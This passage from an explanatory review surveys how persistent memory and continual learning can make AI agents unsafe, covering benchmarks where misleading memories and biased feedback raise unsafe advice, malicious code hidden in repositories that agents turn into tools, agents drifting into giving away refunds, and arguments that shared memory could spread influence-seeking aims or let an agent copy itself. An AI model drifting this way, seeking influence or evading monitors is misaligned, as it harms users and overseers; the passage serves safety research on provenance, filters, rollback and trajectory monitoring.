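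### Misleading memories and biased feedback

Real memories also contain mistakes. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with memories that mixed correct entries with subtly misleading ones. A misleading entry might record that a medicine relieved a headache but omit who shouldn't take it. One part of the benchmark has 108 cases in which the agent gives advice on subjects such as health, money and privacy. Each case has three rounds of related questions, and the agent's answers go into the memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers.

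The team tried two defences. One prompted the model to be critical of what it retrieved, and the other gave it web search and a tool for correcting its memories. The table shows the percentage of advice questions on which the memory misled the model in the third round, as judged by another model. The column without a memory shows how often the model gave the same kind of unsafe advice anyway.

| Model | No memory | Memory | Memory and biased feedback | The same, with safety prompt | The same, with correction tool |
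|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 66.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64.8 | 79.6 | 84.4 | 72.3 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7 | 89.8 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 82.4 |

Memory had the largest effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave good advice most of the time without it. The two Qwen models often gave bad advice even without a memory, so the memory explains only part of their high scores. The correction tool worked far better than the prompt for two of the three models, but much of the improvement may have come from web search, which let them check claims against outside sources. Most models also became worse at spotting misleading entries from one round to the next.

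The other part of *MemEvoBench* gives weaker evidence that memory causes unsafe behaviour. In its 83 cases, an agent uses tools such as email and has memories of earlier workflows that contain mistakes, such as sharing a document without checking who should see it. When Xie and colleagues removed the memory for two models, the results hardly changed. Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 89.2% of third-round cases with or without it. Its rate without a memory also rose from 78.3% in the first round to 89.2% in the third, so the later cases must have been harder. A similar rise in the runs with a memory is therefore not evidence that errors were accumulating.

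The correction tool could also make the agent less safe. When the team replaced its simple memory store with A-MEM, a more structured system, Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 60.2% of first-round workflow cases without the tool and 73.5% with it. Without the tool, the model acted unsafely less often with A-MEM than with no memory, so memory can also make an agent safer.

### From habits to values

These experiments measured whether agents refused requests, gave safe advice or took shortcuts. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, had already argued that new beliefs stored in memory could change how an agent applies its values without changing the values themselves. For example, an agent that has learned to be helpful, honest and harmless towards people might conclude that some AI systems count as people. If it stores that conclusion, it may start to protect those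 systems from its own users.

The same mechanism also stores useful knowledge, such as which folder a report belongs in. Developers therefore can't easily block the beliefs that change behaviour in important ways without also blocking much of what makes the agent better at its job. Herd thought researchers could already study the process by giving a simple agent a memory and tracking its beliefs in a text-based virtual world. The experiments on misevolution partly do this, but they record what agents did rather than what they believed.

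*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the 2026 sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, develops the argument further and describes three ways an agent's goals and values might change after release.

In the simplest case, the agent learns from its work, where nobody has selected the lessons for safety. Developers can remove a training task that rewards dishonesty, but they can't remove every workplace task that does the same. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about how they spend their time.

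An agent may also reason about its own goals. If being helpful conflicts with being harmless, it might decide which matters more, or adopt a broader principle that covers both. An agent with a lasting memory can save that conclusion and start from there the next day. The post notes that researchers disagree about whether agents will question their highest goals or only their plans for achieving them. It also says that better character training should make dramatic changes less likely.

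Finally, values could spread between agents through shared memory. Several copies of a coding agent may already read the same file of notes, so whatever one copy writes there can affect the rest. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that some values would spread more readily than others. An agent that wants to influence the future has a reason to pass that aim on to later agents, while one that just wants to finish its task does not. Over time, a shared memory could accumulate aims that make agents seek influence. No experiment described here has tested this. The closest real case in the post is chatbots that persuaded users to paste prompts elsewhere, which recreated the same persona in other chats.

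### What testing before release can miss

Developers have usually done safety training and testing last, just before releasing a model, but an agent that keeps learning continues to gain experience afterwards. According to the post, tests on an empty memory may therefore reveal little about an agent with months of experience. Developers could fill a memory with invented entries for testing, but it is hard to imitate a history in which each entry led to the next. They could also test the agent at intervals after release, but this would be expensive.

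Filtering training data has a similar problem. Some developers leave dangerous information out of a model's training, but an agent could later find that information and store it in its memory.

How serious these problems are depends on the kind of memory. The post favours updates that people can read and that can't take the agent arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. Plain-text notes fit this description better than unlimited changes to the weights or vectors that many agents share, and they let a developer check what the agent kept from a document. One disadvantage of text is that an agent whose whole personality is in a few files could copy itself by copying them, without stealing any weights.

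Readable notes also have benefits. A monitor can check what an agent has learned as well as what it is doing. If the agent handles a new situation badly, its developer can quickly make a lasting correction. An agent that remembers its past actions can also explain them better, provided it is honest. The post adds that a method that teaches skills well may not teach safe behaviour as well. Zhao and colleagues' refusals, an early example of such a correction, made the agent too cautious.

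Their other results show that a person reading a memory's entries can miss the danger. Every lesson that made their agents less safe was harmless on its own, so a person who checked the lessons one at a time would probably have approved them all. The danger came from having many examples of action and few of refusal. In the refund example, each entry is an accurate record of what happened.

### Provenance, write filters and rollback

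A provenance record shows where an entry came from, when the agent stored it, and what has happened to it since. In the refund example, the record for the late parcel entry would list the shoe case among the memories in the prompt when the agent stored that entry. Once the developer recognized the shoe case as a mistake, they could use the records to find the entries it had influenced.

The number of entries derived from a mistake can grow quickly. If the agent uses each entry on three later tasks and stores a new entry after each task, one mistake leads to 3 new entries, then 9, 27 and 81, for a total of 120 after four generations. Many of these may be good, so someone still has to decide which to delete, even when provenance identifies the entries that might be affected.

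A write filter checks an entry before the agent stores it. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from Shao and colleagues, who tested agents that find software online and turn it into tools for later use. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects, 371 samples in all. Qwen3-235B rejected only 7.28% of them, but 69.0% when the prompt told it to assess each project and refuse unsafe ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 2.70% to 68.5%. Nearly a third of the samples still got through, and because all of them were malicious, the tests don't show how many safe projects the same instruction would make an agent reject.

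Such a filter looks for something wrong in the entry itself, so it would let through an accurate record of a refund or a harmless lesson about filling in web forms. To catch those, the developer would have to test how the agent behaves with each new entry in its memory, which takes much more work than reading the entry.

Rollback restores the memory to an earlier state. In the 100-round customer-service experiment, a developer could have gone back to the memory from round 50 and removed the refund that seems to have caused the collapse, but the agent would also have lost anything useful it had learned since. Rollback also doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, such as paying out refunds or giving someone access to a file.

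Rollback helps only if the developer notices the problem. Shao and colleagues used ten test requests at a time, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a modest decline. If the agent had begun to act unsafely on 10% of requests, there would have been a 35% chance of seeing no unsafe behaviour in ten independent tests.

Research on memory has paid little attention to recovery. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 deal with retrieving memories and 200 with writing them, but only 27 offer any way to roll back decisions that a memory has affected. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds after a memory has become corrupted, or what resources it requires. The survey is not a complete count, but its later searches targeted work on rollback and related safeguards, so it probably doesn't understate their share by much. The survey also proposes a test, so far only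 a pilot, that scores both whether a system's answers are correct and how it changes and repairs its memory.

### Testing where an agent is heading

Developers could study how an agent changes instead of testing it once. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that safety testing for any system that keeps learning should centre on its trajectory, which is how its abilities and tendencies change as it gains experience.

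Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the agent in a sandbox, a controlled environment with simulated users and tasks. They would give the copies different histories, some ordinary and some designed to cause trouble. At regular intervals they would pause the learning, run the usual safety tests and record any change in the results. The customer-service experiment did this on a small scale, testing after every ten conversations.

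The developer could then use the sandbox records to train a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts an agent's behaviour from its present state and upcoming interactions. After release, the monitor would warn the developer if an agent was heading towards unsafe behaviour. Each forecast should include an estimate of its uncertainty, because some trajectories will be harder to predict than others.

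Pacchiardi and colleagues present a proposal with no experiments of their own, and they describe two reasons it might fail. First, small differences can grow, as they do in the weather. If the gap between two agents doubled with every session, a difference of 0.001 would exceed 1 after ten sessions, and no practical measurement of the starting point would be precise enough for a long forecast. Second, an agent may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the sandbox may reveal only some of them. An agent that never meets an unreasonable demand for a refund might stay careful indefinitely, while an identical agent that meets one early might settle into giving money away.

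Sandbox tests can easily miss rare histories that make an agent unsafe. If 1 in 500 histories did so, 100 sandbox runs would miss all of them about 82% of the time, but about 20 of every 10,000 agents in use would become unsafe. A clean set of runs therefore can't prove that no dangerous history exists.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to build systems whose changes are easier to predict. A circuit breaker could pause learning or roll it back when the monitor's forecast becomes too uncertain. Developers could also stop an agent from accumulating experience beyond the range where forecasts have proved reliable. If forecasts were reliable for up to 50 conversations, for instance, the agent would stop learning after 50 until someone tested it again. This limit would block useful lessons as well as harmful ones.
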